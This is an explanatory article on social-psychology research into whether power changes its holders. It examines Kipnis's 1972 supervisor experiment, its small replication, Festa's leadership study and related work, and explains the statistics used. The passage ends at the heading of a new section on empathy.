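# Does Power Change the People Who Hold It? The Metamorphic Effects of Power in Social Psychology

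## What are the metamorphic effects of power, and how are they studied?

The metamorphic effects of power are changes in people who succeed in controlling others. David Kipnis, a psychologist at Temple University, used the term in work published in the 1970s and 1980s. He claimed that people who get their way by giving orders come to credit their orders for the results. They then think less of those who obeyed and more of themselves, and they keep their distance. This can happen even to people who are not cruel or greedy. Kipnis thought that many people who have power in a relationship refuse to share it because they sincerely believe that the others could not cope with a say in decisions.

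Festa (1991), in *Leadership style and leader perceptions of subordinate attributes*, lists six predictions from Kipnis's account. Powerholders will try more often to influence the person they command (the target). They will attribute the target's performance to their own control rather than to the target's ability or motivation. They will also rate the target's worth lower, want more social distance, gain self-esteem, and judge themselves more effective than the target. Kipnis's first experiment, in 1972, supported all of these predictions except the rise in self-esteem.

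All six concern change, which is hard to establish. If bosses think poorly of their staff, power may have lowered their opinion, or people with a low opinion of others may be the ones who seek power and get it. Brian Martin, who reviewed Kipnis's books for Freedom (1992), believed both that hierarchies attract the ambitious and ruthless and that the honest people who sometimes reach the top can quickly go bad there. Lord Acton combined the same two ideas in a letter of 5 April 1887 to the historian Mandell Creighton, who wanted historians to judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. Acton wanted the opposite presumption. He wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", and in the next sentence that great men are "almost always bad men" whom authority then corrupts further (*Acton-Creighton Correspondence*).

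Plato wanted to keep office away from people who would use it for themselves, as Sturm and Antonakis note in *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the research for management scholars. Choosing rulers carefully is a good remedy if bad people seek power, but it helps much less if power corrupts whoever holds it.

Kipnis and his colleagues found in 1976 that people who used strong tactics on their husbands, wives or partners also rated them less favourably. Festa points out that one could just as well argue that these people used strong tactics because they already thought little of their partners.

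### Power, influence, status and personal control

Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have never agreed on what power is, as Overbeck (2010) shows in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*. Most social psychologists now define it as outcome control, meaning that one person has power over another when they control outcomes the other cares about, such as pay, work or punishment. Overbeck attributes part of this definition's appeal to the fact that experimenters can easily hand out this kind of control in a laboratory. Sturm and Antonakis find it too narrow, because a charismatic leader can influence people without controlling anything they need. They define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. This dispute matters little for Kipnis's claim, because the supervisors he studied controlled pay and dismissals, which count as power under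 either definition.

French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, distinguished power from influence, treating power as potential and influence as power in action. For example, a manager who could dismiss a clerk has power over the clerk even if the manager never mentions it. French and Raven traced power to five sources: rewards, punishments, an accepted right to command, the wish to be like someone, and expertise. Kipnis's theory, strictly read, is about influence, because it concerns people who give directions and see others comply. Many later experiments only put people in a position of power, or remind them of one, and observe what they do next. These experiments bear on the wider question of whether power changes people, but they test Kipnis's explanation only loosely.

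Status is the respect that other people give. Power and status usually rise together, but *Status, power, and intergroup relations* (2016) distinguishes them, treating power as resources and status as prestige. A familiar example of power without status is the rude government clerk, who can hold up an application but gets little respect. Kellogg School (2011) used this example to introduce a study which found that people in roles with power but little status tended to demean others. Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Blader and Chen in which status was associated with fairer treatment of others and power with less fair treatment.

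Finally, personal control is influence over the course of one's own life. A senior post usually brings more of it, but a freelance translator may have plenty without managing anyone. In *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not*, Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018) measured both personal control and power over others in three surveys. People who reported more power over others also reported more aggression or more readiness to exploit people. After statistical adjustment for power over others, personal control was associated with less of both. A study that measures only a person's rank will therefore mix two things that may have opposite effects.

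### What researchers count as corruption

The word "corruption" suggests bribes and embezzlement. Psychologists use it for a much wider range of outcomes:

- lower regard for others, which includes stereotyping and devaluation (rating a target's work, ability or worth below what the same performance would otherwise earn);
- less feeling for others, such as weaker compassion for someone in distress;
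- objectification, or valuing people by how useful they are to one's own goals;
- self-serving or harmful conduct, such as cheating, bullying, or taking money at other people's expense.

Powerful people's thoughts and feelings about others may not match how they treat them. A manager can underrate a clerk and still pay the clerk fairly, and a surgeon can feel very little at the sight of pain and still treat every patient with care. Brauer and Bourhis (2006), in *Social power*, separate how powerful people judge others from how they behave. They report that powerful people see others more stereotypically and judge them more negatively. They also report that powerful people act more often and more variably, which does not necessarily mean that they act worse.

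Most studies in this field measure ratings rather than misdeeds. Overbeck puts "corrupt" in quotation marks when she describes the patterns in Kipnis's 1972 results, which she lists as harsher tactics, less appreciation of subordinates and less interest in knowing them as people. In their first survey, Cislak and colleagues measured even verbal aggression by questionnaire, asking people to rate descriptions of themselves, such as being unable to avoid arguing with anyone who holds a different view. Some experiments do involve real losses, including one by Bendahan and colleagues (2014) that Sturm and Antonakis describe, in which people with more power over a shared payout were more inclined to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

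### How to read the numbers

A hypothetical experiment illustrates how researchers study the metamorphic effects of power. Ninety volunteers draw slips from a hat. Thirty become supervisors who control another person's pay, thirty become subordinates whose pay someone else controls, and thirty do the same work with nobody in charge. Everyone then rates the same report, written by a clerk they have never met, from 0 to 10.

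Drawing slips is random assignment. Because chance alone decides who gets which role, arrogant people should turn up about equally often in all three groups. Any difference in the marks must then come from the roles or from luck, rather than from differences in who seeks power.

Suppose the supervisors give the report 6 on average and the subordinates give it 7. Either having power lowered the marks or lacking it raised them. If the neutral group, the thirty people with nobody in charge, also averages 7, then power lowered the marks; if it averages 6, then lacking power raised them. The difference between these two effects is easy to miss in the literature. Guinote and Chen (2018), in *Power as Active Self*, cite a 2007 paper by Wojciszke and Struzynska-Kujalowicz as showing that powerholders have higher self-esteem. Mead et al. (2018) cite the same paper as showing that power did not change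 self-esteem, compared with equal control over a task. Both may be right if powerholders differed from the powerless but not from people with equal control.

Suppose the neutral group did give an average mark of 7. Whether a one-point gap is large depends on how much marks vary within each group. This is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's mark and the average. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the gap is half a standard deviation, and researchers report an effect size of d = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' marks overlap a great deal. About 69 per cent of the neutral group would mark the report higher than the average supervisor did, compared with 50 per cent if power made no difference.

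The gap could still be due to chance. With thirty people in each group, a gap of a point or more would appear about 6 times in 100 even if power had no effect. That figure is the p-value. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5 in 100, so this experiment would fall just short. Small experiments often miss real effects for this reason, and those that do reach significance tend to overestimate the effect.

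Without random assignment, a researcher could ask ninety office employees how much power they have and compare their answers with their scores on a test. This would give a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to +1. A d of 0.5 between two groups of equal size corresponds to an r of about 0.24. In the first survey by Cislak and colleagues, of 793 adults in Poland, power over others correlated with verbal aggression at 0.18. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, here about 3 per cent. A correlation of any size does not show which of the two came first.

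### Four ways of studying power

Galinsky, Rucker and Magee, in their review *Power*, sort the ways of making people feel powerful into structural (roles), experiential (memories), semantic (words) and physical (postures) methods. Other researchers instead measure the power that people already have.

Of the methods used to study power, giving people a role comes closest to actually holding it. Kipnis used this method in 1972, and Festa later used it with 131 leaders, each of whom led two subordinates through a problem-solving task. Festa instructed some to lead autocratically and others democratically, then told each group that its performance was low, average or high, regardless of how it had actually done. Kipnis's theory implies that the autocratic leaders should have thought less of their subordinates, but the two kinds of leader showed no significant difference in how they rated their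 subordinates or themselves. Leaders who were told that their group had done well rated both their subordinates and themselves more highly.

Economists use a simpler version, the dictator game, in which one randomly chosen player divides a sum of money and the others must accept the division. Sturm and Antonakis favour such games because the decisions cost somebody real money. With random assignment, either kind of study can show that the role caused a difference, but not, by itself, which part of the role caused it, since a supervisor also has more responsibility and perhaps more to attend to. Overbeck adds that power in the laboratory is usually one-sided, whereas a real manager's pay often depends on how well the staff perform.

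The recall essay is cheaper and very common. Researchers ask some participants to write about an incident in which they controlled whether someone else got what they wanted, or were in a position to evaluate them. Others write about a time when they were the subordinate, or about what they did yesterday. Random assignment works here as well, but it tests only the effect of remembering power, since nobody gains control over anyone. Participants may also guess what the researcher expects. Recalling power and holding it can produce different results. Mead et al. report that recalling a time of power raised self-esteem in one study, while actual power over a group task left it unchanged in two others.

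Priming is subtler still, and is meant to keep participants from guessing the purpose of the exercise. They unscramble sentences that contain words about power, sit in a high-status person's chair, or hold an expansive posture. But these tasks are even further from having real control over another person, so an effect shows at most what the idea or bodily feeling of power can do.

Since each method has its own weaknesses, a result is more credible when several methods support it. In *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity*, Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) put 76 people into high- or low-power positions, primed 134 with words, and asked 96 to recall a situation. The last two of these studies also included neutral or control groups. The researchers concluded that power makes people more sensitive to others, which is not what one would expect from Kipnis's theory.

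The remaining approach is to measure power where it already exists. Researchers may record structural power, the power that comes with a position, or use a questionnaire such as the Sense of Power Scale, which asks people how powerful they feel in their relationships. The two measures can differ because people in high positions may feel constrained by what others expect. Only this approach can study people who have held power for years, but researchers can't randomly assign who holds it. Guinote and Chen describe a study of the hotel industry in which managers spent less time than their subordinates reading about the personal qualities of simulated job candidates. Being a manager may have caused this difference, or people who already paid less attention to such information may have been more likely to be promoted.

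## What did Kipnis's supervisors do with their powers?

Kipnis avoided this problem in 1972 by handing out the power himself. In *Does Power Corrupt?*, he had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company from a distance. Half of the students had institutional powers, which let them transfer or dismiss workers and raise or cut their pay. The other half did the same job without these powers, so they had to rely on persuasion. Kipnis told both groups that they could motivate their workers by any means available to them.

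Kipnis's supervisors with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers. They relied on persuasion alone in only 32 of these (16 per cent) and drew on their powers in the other 166. These figures are reported in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), an undergraduate thesis at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Canada, that repeated the experiment on a small scale.

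The supervisors without powers used persuasion every time because they had no alternative, so the 16 per cent figure is more informative than its contrast with 100 per cent. Every supervisor could explain what was needed, encourage the workers or appeal to their pride, but those who could also use pay and punishment usually did. Kipnis, Schmidt and Wilkinson later found something similar in a study of how people try to get their way at work. According to MacLellan's summary of their 1980 results, people used rational tactics most often on their superiors, less often on co-workers and least often on subordinates.

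The supervisors' use of their powers doesn't show that they abused them. Overbeck describes their tactics as harsh, but their powers included raises, and promising one is hardly harsh. The students may also have thought the experimenter wanted them to use these powers, which is a reasonable guess when an experimenter asks someone to motivate some workers and then lists several ways to reward and punish them. The supervisors' opinions of their workers afterwards are a better test of Kipnis's claim.

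### What the supervisors thought of their workers

Kipnis asked the supervisors to rate their workers' ability and value to the company, and to say whether they would rehire the workers and recommend them for promotion. Supervisors with powers gave significantly lower ratings than those without. Among the supervisors with powers, those who had tried to influence their workers more often tended to rate the workers' worth lower.

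Supervisors without powers were also almost three times as likely as those with powers to attribute the workers' effort to the workers' own motivation. Those with powers more often attributed it to something external, such as pay, which they controlled. Kipnis made this difference central to his theory of why power lowers people's opinion of others.

Kipnis then asked the supervisors whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke. Only 35 per cent of those with powers said yes, compared with 79 per cent of those without. Kipnis took this as a sign that supervisors with powers wanted to keep their distance from the workers. But a supervisor who had just threatened to cut a stranger's pay may have declined because they expected an awkward conversation.

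The two groups did not differ in self-esteem, and Mead et al. conclude that self-esteem cannot explain the corrupting influence of power. If they are right, the supervisors came to think less of their workers, but their own self-esteem did not rise.

### Why identical output matters

In an ordinary company, a manager's low opinion of the staff may be correct. Staff who work under threat may do the minimum, or the company may have given its toughest managers the weakest teams. To test whether power distorts a manager's judgement, a researcher needs managers with and without power to judge identical work.

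An experimenter can control how much workers produce by inventing the workers. In the 2013 experiment, MacLellan told participants that their subordinates were in another room, when there were no subordinates, and decided in advance how much each would produce. MacLellan does not say whether Kipnis's workers were also fictitious, but presents the 2013 procedure as an update of Kipnis's for the age of email, so the idea of inventing them most likely came from Kipnis.

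Because the workers were fictitious, they could not resent a threat, work harder for a bonus or charm the boss, and their output was the same whatever the supervisor did. If supervisors with powers still gave lower ratings, the cause must lie in their own position and what they did with it. No real worker suffered from the supervisors' decisions, which matters for the later question of whether power can change people when it has no victims.

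Some of the devaluation that Kipnis found may be reasonable, even though the workers' output was identical. Suppose that two workers each produce ten units, one for normal pay and the other after a raise. The second worker has cost the company more for the same result, so a supervisor could fairly rate that worker's value to the company lower. The supervisor might also doubt that the worker would do as well next time without extra money, and so hesitate to rehire them. This explanation works less well for ratings of ability, since a raise does not make anyone less able.

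The link between frequent influence attempts and low ratings is harder to interpret, because Kipnis did not control how often each supervisor intervened. He fixed the workers' output, so worse work cannot explain the low ratings, but a supervisor who was hard to please may have both given more orders and given lower ratings.

### What 28 students cannot show

The percentages come from only 28 students, split into two groups of 14. The 35 and 79 per cent who wanted to meet a worker correspond to about 5 supervisors with powers and 11 without. If the powers made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still arise by chance about 5 times in 100, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. If one more supervisor with powers had said yes, that figure would have been about 12 in 100. The true gap could plausibly be anything from under 10 percentage points to more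 than 60.

The 198 influence attempts came from the same 14 people, who made about 14 each on average. Attempts by one person tend to resemble each other. A supervisor who starts by offering bonuses, for example, will probably keep offering them. The 198 attempts therefore provide much less information than attempts by 198 different people would.

Because the groups were small, Kipnis's result is also better evidence that the ratings fell than of how far they fell. With 14 people in each group, the usual test gives a significant result only if the two averages are at least 0.78 standard deviations apart, which is close to a large effect. If the powers' real effect were medium, at 0.5, any experiment of this size that detected it would overstate it by more than half.

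The finding on self-esteem has the opposite weakness, because Kipnis may have missed a real increase in his supervisors' self-esteem. An experiment with 14 people per group has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. On its own, his experiment therefore gives only weak support to the conclusion that Mead et al. draw.

The comparison group also limits what the experiment can show. Overbeck points out that the supervisors without special powers still had a boss's accepted right to command. Kipnis therefore compared two kinds of boss, and the experiment cannot show whether being a boss changes people. Overbeck suggests that the power to reward and punish may differ in kind from a mere right to command, rather than simply being more power, and may affect relationships differently. If so, the results might not apply to a committee chair or a senior colleague who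 directs other people's work but cannot change their pay.

Kipnis also had no neutral group for comparison. Supervisors with powers may have undervalued their workers, but supervisors who could only make requests may also have overvalued workers who seemed to respond out of goodwill. Only undervaluing would count as a metamorphic effect of power.

Finally, all the participants were business students. The abstract of Kipnis's article calls them undergraduates, but MacLellan calls them MBA students. This matters a little because MBA students are often older and may already have managed people. MacLellan worries that business students may be unusually manipulative, citing a 1973 study by Siegel in which MBA students scored higher than working managers on a test of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). MacLellan also cites a study in which Cadsby and Maynes gave people tokens worth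 real money and let them contribute to a common pot, which paid a bonus if the group put in enough. Nurses contributed more readily than business and economics students.

This cannot explain the gap between Kipnis's two groups, since both were made up of business students. But power may have a stronger effect on people already inclined to manipulate others. If so, an experiment with nurses might have found a smaller gap, or none.

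### A replication with seven people

By 2013, Kipnis's experiment was 41 years old, and MacLellan had searched the literature and found no published replication of it. MacLellan also wrote to a number of experts on power and organisations, including Overbeck, and none knew of one.

MacLellan emailed every student on the MBA and international development programmes at two universities. Seven took part: four MBA students, whose average age was 35, and three development students, whose average age was 23. Each sat alone at a computer and supervised two supposed students next door who were filling in a Sudoku puzzle for base pay of $5. MacLellan told the participants the study was about whether managers are less effective when they supervise by email.

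The supposed workers did three rounds of three minutes each, and an assistant emailed the supervisor their output after every round. The standard was ten correct numbers. One worker produced 11, 10 and then 13, while the other produced 7 twice and then 12. Supervisors wrote to each worker after the first and second rounds, so all of them saw a weak worker improve sharply after their second message. On Kipnis's theory, a powerholder would credit this kind of success to their own orders.

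Four of the supervisors could offer a worker a $2 bonus per round, threaten to deduct $2, or threaten dismissal. The other three could use only persuasion. With four messages from each supervisor, there were 28 in total, and MacLellan recorded a use of power in only two of them. One was among the 16 messages from supervisors with powers. The other was among the 12 from supervisors without them, so somebody apparently threatened a punishment that they had no authority to impose. (MacLellan's results section has the two groups the other way round, but four supervisors writing four messages each makes 16.)

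MacLellan compared this with the 84 per cent of attempts in which Kipnis's supervisors used their powers, and suggested that the open use of power had become less acceptable at work. But MacLellan's count of two includes only threats of punishment. The instructions also listed bonuses among the supervisors' powers, and all four supervisors with powers offered their workers a $2 raise. If raises count, at least 4 of the 16 messages used power, and possibly all 16 did. Kipnis's 84 per cent falls within that range, so the pilot gives no reason to think supervisors have become more reluctant to use power. They may have come to prefer rewards to threats, but testing that would require separate counts of each from both experiments.

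MacLellan also found no significant difference in how the two groups rated their workers or themselves, but with only seven supervisors this was almost bound to happen. Even if all four supervisors with powers had rated their workers lower than all three without, a standard test based on the order of the ratings would have given a p-value of 0.057, just short of significance. The result therefore does not count against Kipnis.

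Two features of the procedure could also have hidden a real effect. Three of the seven participants openly questioned whether the workers existed, and someone who doubts that a worker is real has little reason to form an opinion of them. Before the task, MacLellan also asked every participant to describe someone they had held power over and to answer questions about that relationship. This closely resembles a recall essay and may have made the supervisors without powers feel powerful too, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

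MacLellan mainly wanted to find out whether the procedure was practical, which a pilot of this size can show. The email version ran as planned, but a $10 gift card for an hour's work attracted very few people, and the cover story did not convince everyone. MacLellan also noticed that the supervisors had nothing to gain from better work except pride, and recommended tying their reward to their workers' output. That would make the task more like real management, but it would also change what the experiment tests, because people may judge workers differently when their own pay depends on those workers' output.

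### Other studies of power and ratings

Better evidence on the ratings comes from studies with other designs. Georgesen and Harris (1998), in *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?*, combined the available studies of power and performance evaluation in a meta-analysis and found that the more power evaluators had, the more negatively they rated others and the more positively they rated themselves. The first finding agrees with what Kipnis reported about his supervisors. The second is compatible with his result on self-esteem, because people can think they did a job well without having a higher opinion of themselves in general.

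Georgesen and Harris also found that the size of these effects depended more on the studies' methods than on any other factor they examined. Differences in method may help explain why Festa, unlike Kipnis, found no gap in ratings. Festa's leaders worked with real people, and Festa varied their leadership style, whereas Kipnis varied whether supervisors could reward and punish.

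## Why would controlling people lower one's opinion of them?

Kipnis's explanation depends on how powerholders account for other people's behaviour. If a manager says "I insist that you do what I say" and the employee obeys, the manager can reasonably conclude that the order produced the result. A manager who explains what is needed and leaves the decision to the employee has less reason to think so. Festa quotes this example from a 1984 work by Kipnis, whose theory amounts to a chain of events:

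1. The powerholder uses a strong tactic, such as an order or a threat.
2. The target complies.
3. The powerholder concludes that the order caused the behaviour, rather than the target's own choice.
4. The powerholder thinks less of the target, who seems to act only when pushed.
5. The powerholder keeps more distance from the target.
6. The powerholder gives more orders, because the target seems to need them, and the sequence starts again.

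The weakest step in this chain is from "I caused this" to "this person is worth less". Kipnis suggested in 1972, borrowing from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, that Western people dislike any reminder that their own will might not be free. They may therefore avoid, and even feel some contempt for, people who seem not to control their own behaviour. This is speculation, and it can't be true in every case. A conductor directs every entry in a symphony and may still admire the players, because following the beat takes great skill. The idea is more plausible for work that anyone could do if they tried, where the main question is whether a worker would bother.

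### Two managers with the same output

Suppose Ana and Ben each manage a clerk who processes 40 insurance claims a day. Ana orders her clerk to do 40 and checks the count every evening. Ben mentions that the office needs about 40 and doesn't check. Ben can attribute the result only to his clerk's own effort. Ana can attribute it to her clerk's effort or to her orders, and she can't tell how much each contributed because she has never seen the clerk work without orders.

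Suppose also that 60 in every 100 clerks would process 40 claims unprompted, and the rest would do so only under orders. Ben now knows that his clerk is one of the 60. Ana has learned nothing about hers, because all 100 would have met her target. She should still put the chance that her clerk is self-motivated at 60 per cent.

Ana should therefore think less of her clerk than Ben thinks of his, even if the two clerks are equally keen. But she has no reason to think less of her clerk than she did at the start. Sound reasoning about causes can explain why giving orders stops a good opinion from forming, but not why an opinion would fall. For that, Kipnis needs another explanation, such as contempt for people who seem controlled. Comparing controlling bosses with permissive ones cannot show whether Ana's opinion fell or only failed to rise, because she would rate her clerk lower than Ben rates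 his in both cases.

Ana's opinion is also hard to correct, because she can't find out what the clerk would do without orders while she keeps giving them. Kipnis argued in 1987 that metamorphic effects are most likely when people control others routinely, never check whether their methods work, act without the target's consent or awareness, and restrict the target's choices.

### Supervisors who watched one worker more closely

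An experiment that Strickland published in 1958, before Kipnis's theory, closely resembles the case of Ana and Ben. Male undergraduates supervised two workers on a dull arithmetic task, with a cash bonus for good results. The workers were fictitious. Strickland let each supervisor check one worker in nine of ten rounds and the other in two, then reported that both had produced the same amount. The supervisors trusted the closely watched worker less. When they could choose whom to watch in later rounds, they mostly chose that worker again.

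Strickland had picked the closely watched worker at random, so the supervisors' earlier opinions cannot explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that controlling someone can lead to more control. It is weaker evidence that control lowers the supervisor's opinion of the worker, because the supervisors may simply have learned more about the worker who performed well unwatched.

Kruglanski tested two other explanations in 1970. Supervisors might talk themselves into distrusting a worker to justify having watched the worker so closely, or they might distrust the worker because they expect to be resented for it. The two experiments supported neither explanation and favoured Strickland's, that supervisors draw a sensible inference from what they have seen.

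In 1978 McFillen gave each supervisor four fictitious workers, two successful and two unsuccessful, and varied whether the supervisor could reward them, penalise them or do both. The supervisors' opinions depended mainly on how well the workers did, and the kind of power made no systematic difference. McFillen cautioned that using power might still change a supervisor's opinions, even if the kind of power held did not.

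### Couples and housemaids

In 1976, Kipnis, Castell, Gergen and Mauch looked for the same effects in real relationships by studying dating and married couples, and women who employed housemaids. Among the couples, people who used strong tactics had more control over decisions, expressed less affection and rated their partners less favourably. Festa counts the housemaid study as further support for the theory. The women who employed housemaids were more like Kipnis's supervisors than the couples were, because an employer controls a housemaid's pay and can dismiss her.

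The housemaid study, like the couples study, cannot show that giving orders came before the low opinion. An employer may give more instructions to a housemaid who does the job badly, and Kipnis could not hold the quality of real housework constant as he had done with his supervisors' results. Researchers would need to measure what people thought of each other before the orders began, and then track those opinions over time.

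According to MacLellan, a 1979 study by Brief, Aldag and Russell shows that powerholders sometimes credit their own authoritarian supervision for their subordinates' efforts. This supports the "I caused this" part of the chain, though the belief may be accurate. For example, a head chef who inspects every plate may be right that the inspections keep standards up.

People also claim too much credit when nobody is in charge. In 1979, Ross and Sicoly separately asked husbands and wives how responsible each spouse was for twenty activities in their shared life. Overall, people saw their own contribution as greater than their spouse's and also remembered more of what they had done themselves. A boss who takes credit for a subordinate's work may be showing the same ordinary bias. Researchers can attribute the behavior to power only if they show that bosses overclaim more than other people.

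### Paper aeroplanes

In 1981, Kipnis, Schmidt, Price and Stitt ran the first experiment on leadership style and metamorphic effects. They randomly chose undergraduates to lead groups of five other students in making paper aeroplanes, and instructed some leaders in writing to be autocratic and others to be democratic. They then compared two reasons why democratic leaders might rate their groups more highly. One was that democratic leadership produces better work, which deserves better ratings. The other, proposed by Kipnis, was that leaders who avoid controlling tactics see their workers as self-motivated and so rate them highly.

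The first explanation failed, because leadership style had almost no correlation with how many aeroplanes the groups made (0.04). The correlations Festa reports fit Kipnis's explanation better. Leaders who used more controlling tactics, according to questionnaires that they and their subordinates completed, judged their workers to be less self-motivated (−0.36) and rated the workers' performance lower (−0.31). These two judgements were closely related (0.65).

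If controlling tactics affected the ratings only by changing what leaders thought of their workers' motivation, the correlation between tactics and ratings should be −0.36 times 0.65, or about −0.23. The actual figure was −0.31, so most of the link could have arisen this way. But leaders might instead have decided early on that their workers were unmotivated, and therefore become more controlling and given lower ratings. That would also produce a correlation of about −0.23, so although the correlations fit Kipnis's explanation, they don't show whether the controlling tactics or the low opinion of workers' motivation came first.

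Random assignment could in principle settle the question, because the researchers decided which leaders were told to be autocratic. But the evidence from this comparison was much weaker. Autocratic instructions correlated at −0.16 with judgements of motivation and −0.14 with ratings of performance, and neither correlation was significant. Some leaders evidently did not follow their instructions very closely. If the instructions had only a moderate effect on behaviour (a correlation of about 0.45), Kipnis's theory would predict a correlation of about −0.14 between the instructions and the ratings. The result is therefore compatible with his theory, but also with no effect.

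Nearly all the groups made plenty of aeroplanes, so the experiment could not show what happens after a failure. Kipnis and his colleagues expected controlling leaders to blame their workers for poor results, even though these leaders would take the credit for success.

### Festa's test of the chain

Festa designed his dissertation at the City University of New York partly to fill this gap. Each of his 131 leaders had fifteen minutes to get two subordinates of the same sex to rank six baseball teams from batting statistics for the 1959 season. The leaders could not do any of the calculations themselves. Festa told the autocratic leaders to make every decision alone, interrupt their subordinates and forcefully attack opposing views. He told the democratic leaders to consult their subordinates and give no orders. Afterwards every group was told that it had placed one, three or all six teams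 correctly, a score Festa had chosen at random.

The groups' real scores did not differ significantly, at 3.0 teams out of six under autocratic leaders and 3.5 under democratic ones. The leaders' average answers were as follows.

| What leaders were asked | Autocratic | Democratic | Told "one correct" | Told "all six correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused the result? (1 = leader, 7 = subordinates) | 3.85 | 4.52 | 3.91 | 4.49 |
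| How well did the subordinate perform? (1 to 5) | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.36 | 3.94 |
| How good are the subordinate's personal qualities? (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.84 | 4.15 |
| How much distance do you want? (1 to 5) | 2.43 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 2.35 |

Autocratic leaders gave themselves significantly more of the credit or blame for the result than democratic leaders did, as Kipnis would expect. But they rated their subordinates' performance slightly higher and wanted no more distance from them. Believing that they had caused the result does not appear to have made them devalue their subordinates, and this step is also the weakest in Kipnis's argument. Festa adds that the autocratic leaders were probably right about their own importance, because they had made more of the decisions.

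The invented scores had a much larger effect. Leaders who were told that their group had placed every team correctly rated their subordinates' performance about half a point higher than leaders told it had placed only one. They also thought better of their subordinates' personal qualities, although the scores were unrelated to how the groups had done. Festa concluded that people assume a successful group must have had capable and hard-working members.

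The predicted blame for failure did not appear either. Leaders of supposedly unsuccessful groups assigned themselves slightly more of the responsibility than leaders of successful ones, which Festa called a modesty effect. Among autocratic leaders, the reported score did not significantly affect how they divided responsibility.

### Is an assigned style a fair test?

The autocratic leaders had an obvious excuse for their behaviour, because Festa had told them to act that way. He had also told them that adapting quickly to an assigned style was a sign of leadership ability. A manager who keeps having to give someone orders might ordinarily conclude that the person is incapable, but Festa's leaders had no need to draw that conclusion.

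This objection has limits, because Kipnis's main argument is that powerholders see their orders as the cause of the target's behaviour, and an order can have this effect regardless of whose idea it was. The instructions given to the autocratic leaders may have stopped them from inferring that their subordinates were incapable, but these leaders still took more responsibility for the results.

A more serious problem is that the leaders may not have been very autocratic. The two kinds of leader rated their own behavior about two standard deviations apart on a questionnaire about giving orders and consulting others. Their subordinates answered the same questions and reported a gap of only about half a standard deviation. Each subordinate saw only one leader and did not know what to look for, so subordinates may have missed some of the difference. But the leaders knew what Festa wanted and may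 have exaggerated it.

Whether Festa's results count against Kipnis's theory depends on whether the leaders or their subordinates described the leaders' behaviour accurately. Suppose controlling tactics lower ratings as strongly as the correlation of −0.31 in the aeroplane experiment suggests. If the leaders were accurate, autocratic leaders should have rated their subordinates' performance about a third of a point lower than democratic leaders did. Festa's autocratic leaders instead gave ratings 0.15 points higher, which is hard to reconcile with a gap that large. If the subordinates were accurate, the expected gap is only about a tenth of a point, which an experiment with 131 leaders would usually miss.

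The evidence on personal qualities is less clear. Autocratic leaders rated their subordinates' qualities about 0.1 points lower, as Kipnis predicted, but the difference was well within the range of chance. Leaders who described their own behaviour as more democratic rated their subordinates' qualities more highly, with a small but significant correlation of 0.18. As in the aeroplane experiment, leaders' reported behaviour was more closely related to their opinions than their assigned style was. Festa suggests that people who like to take control may already have a low opinion of others, in which case the researcher's instructions would have little effect on that opinion.

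Festa's experiment also lacked several conditions that Kipnis considered important. The leaders gave orders for 15 minutes, not routinely, and soon received a score that seemed to show whether their methods had worked. They could not cut pay or dismiss anyone. Their subordinates may have complied because they wanted to do well, particularly since a good score would earn entry to a lottery with a $100 first prize.

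Festa's leaders also sat with the people they commanded. He points out that the clearest support for Kipnis came from experiments with fictitious or unseen workers, and suspects that the effects may not occur at all when people meet face to face. A supervisor who never meets a worker can judge the worker by little except output and the orders the supervisor gave. A leader who has spent fifteen minutes with someone also knows whether that person was quick, funny or helpful, and may find it harder to be harsh while watching them react.

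### How people see themselves after persuading someone

Kipnis continued to study the effects of different tactics into the 1990s. In *Changes in Self-Perceptions as a Result of Successfully Persuading Others* (Rind and Kipnis, 1999), participants persuaded someone to attend a campus meeting supporting a cause that the participant favoured and the other person opposed. The other person worked for the researchers and always agreed. Participants used rational argument, authority, or door-in-the-face, which means making a large request that the other person will refuse and then a smaller one that seems reasonable by comparison.

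Everyone succeeded, but their views of themselves varied with the technique they used. Those who used rational argument described themselves as intelligent and friendly. Those who used authority described themselves as dominant and unfriendly, and those who used door-in-the-face described themselves as submissive. Participants' opinions of the person they had persuaded also varied with the technique, as Rind and Kipnis had predicted from a 1994 study by O'Neal, Kipnis and Craig.

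These results support the general idea that a tactic can affect the person who uses it, even when it produces the same result as other tactics, but they fit less well with Kipnis's original prediction that successful control raises self-esteem. People who call themselves dominant may feel powerful, but few would be proud of being unfriendly. Rind and Kipnis warned that controlling or deceptive techniques can lead people to devalue themselves as well as others.

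Some of these self-descriptions may only be accurate reports of what the participants had just done. Someone who has pulled rank on a stranger has behaved in a dominant and rather unfriendly way, and can say so without having changed. The evidence of change would be stronger if participants still saw themselves as dominant a week later, or treated the next person they met more harshly.

### What the combined studies say about cause

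The meta-analysis by Georgesen and Harris gives a broader view than any of these experiments. Its main result, as Kipnis would expect, is that people with more power rate others lower and themselves higher. But a meta-analysis can establish cause only as well as the studies in it. Combining many surveys of managers would give a more precise correlation without showing whether power came before the low opinions. Experiments that assign power at random can show this, but without a neutral group they can't show whether the ratings changed because some people gained power or because others lacked it.

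The results depended so heavily on the studies' methods that their average is a poor guide to how much a particular manager's opinion of their workers would fall after a promotion. Whether an experiment used unseen workers or real ones could greatly affect its results, yet researchers may make that choice mainly for convenience.

If power does lower ratings, it may do so for a different reason than the one Kipnis described. MacLellan discusses Fiske's explanation, in which powerholders pay less attention to their subordinates and rely on stereotypes instead. A manager with forty staff might underrate a good worker because the manager had barely noticed the work, without ever thinking "I caused this". But power does not always make people inattentive. Overbeck and Park had people exchange emails about a meeting while playing either a professor or a student, and those playing professors later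 remembered more of the emails' content.

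## Do people with power feel less for those who suffer?

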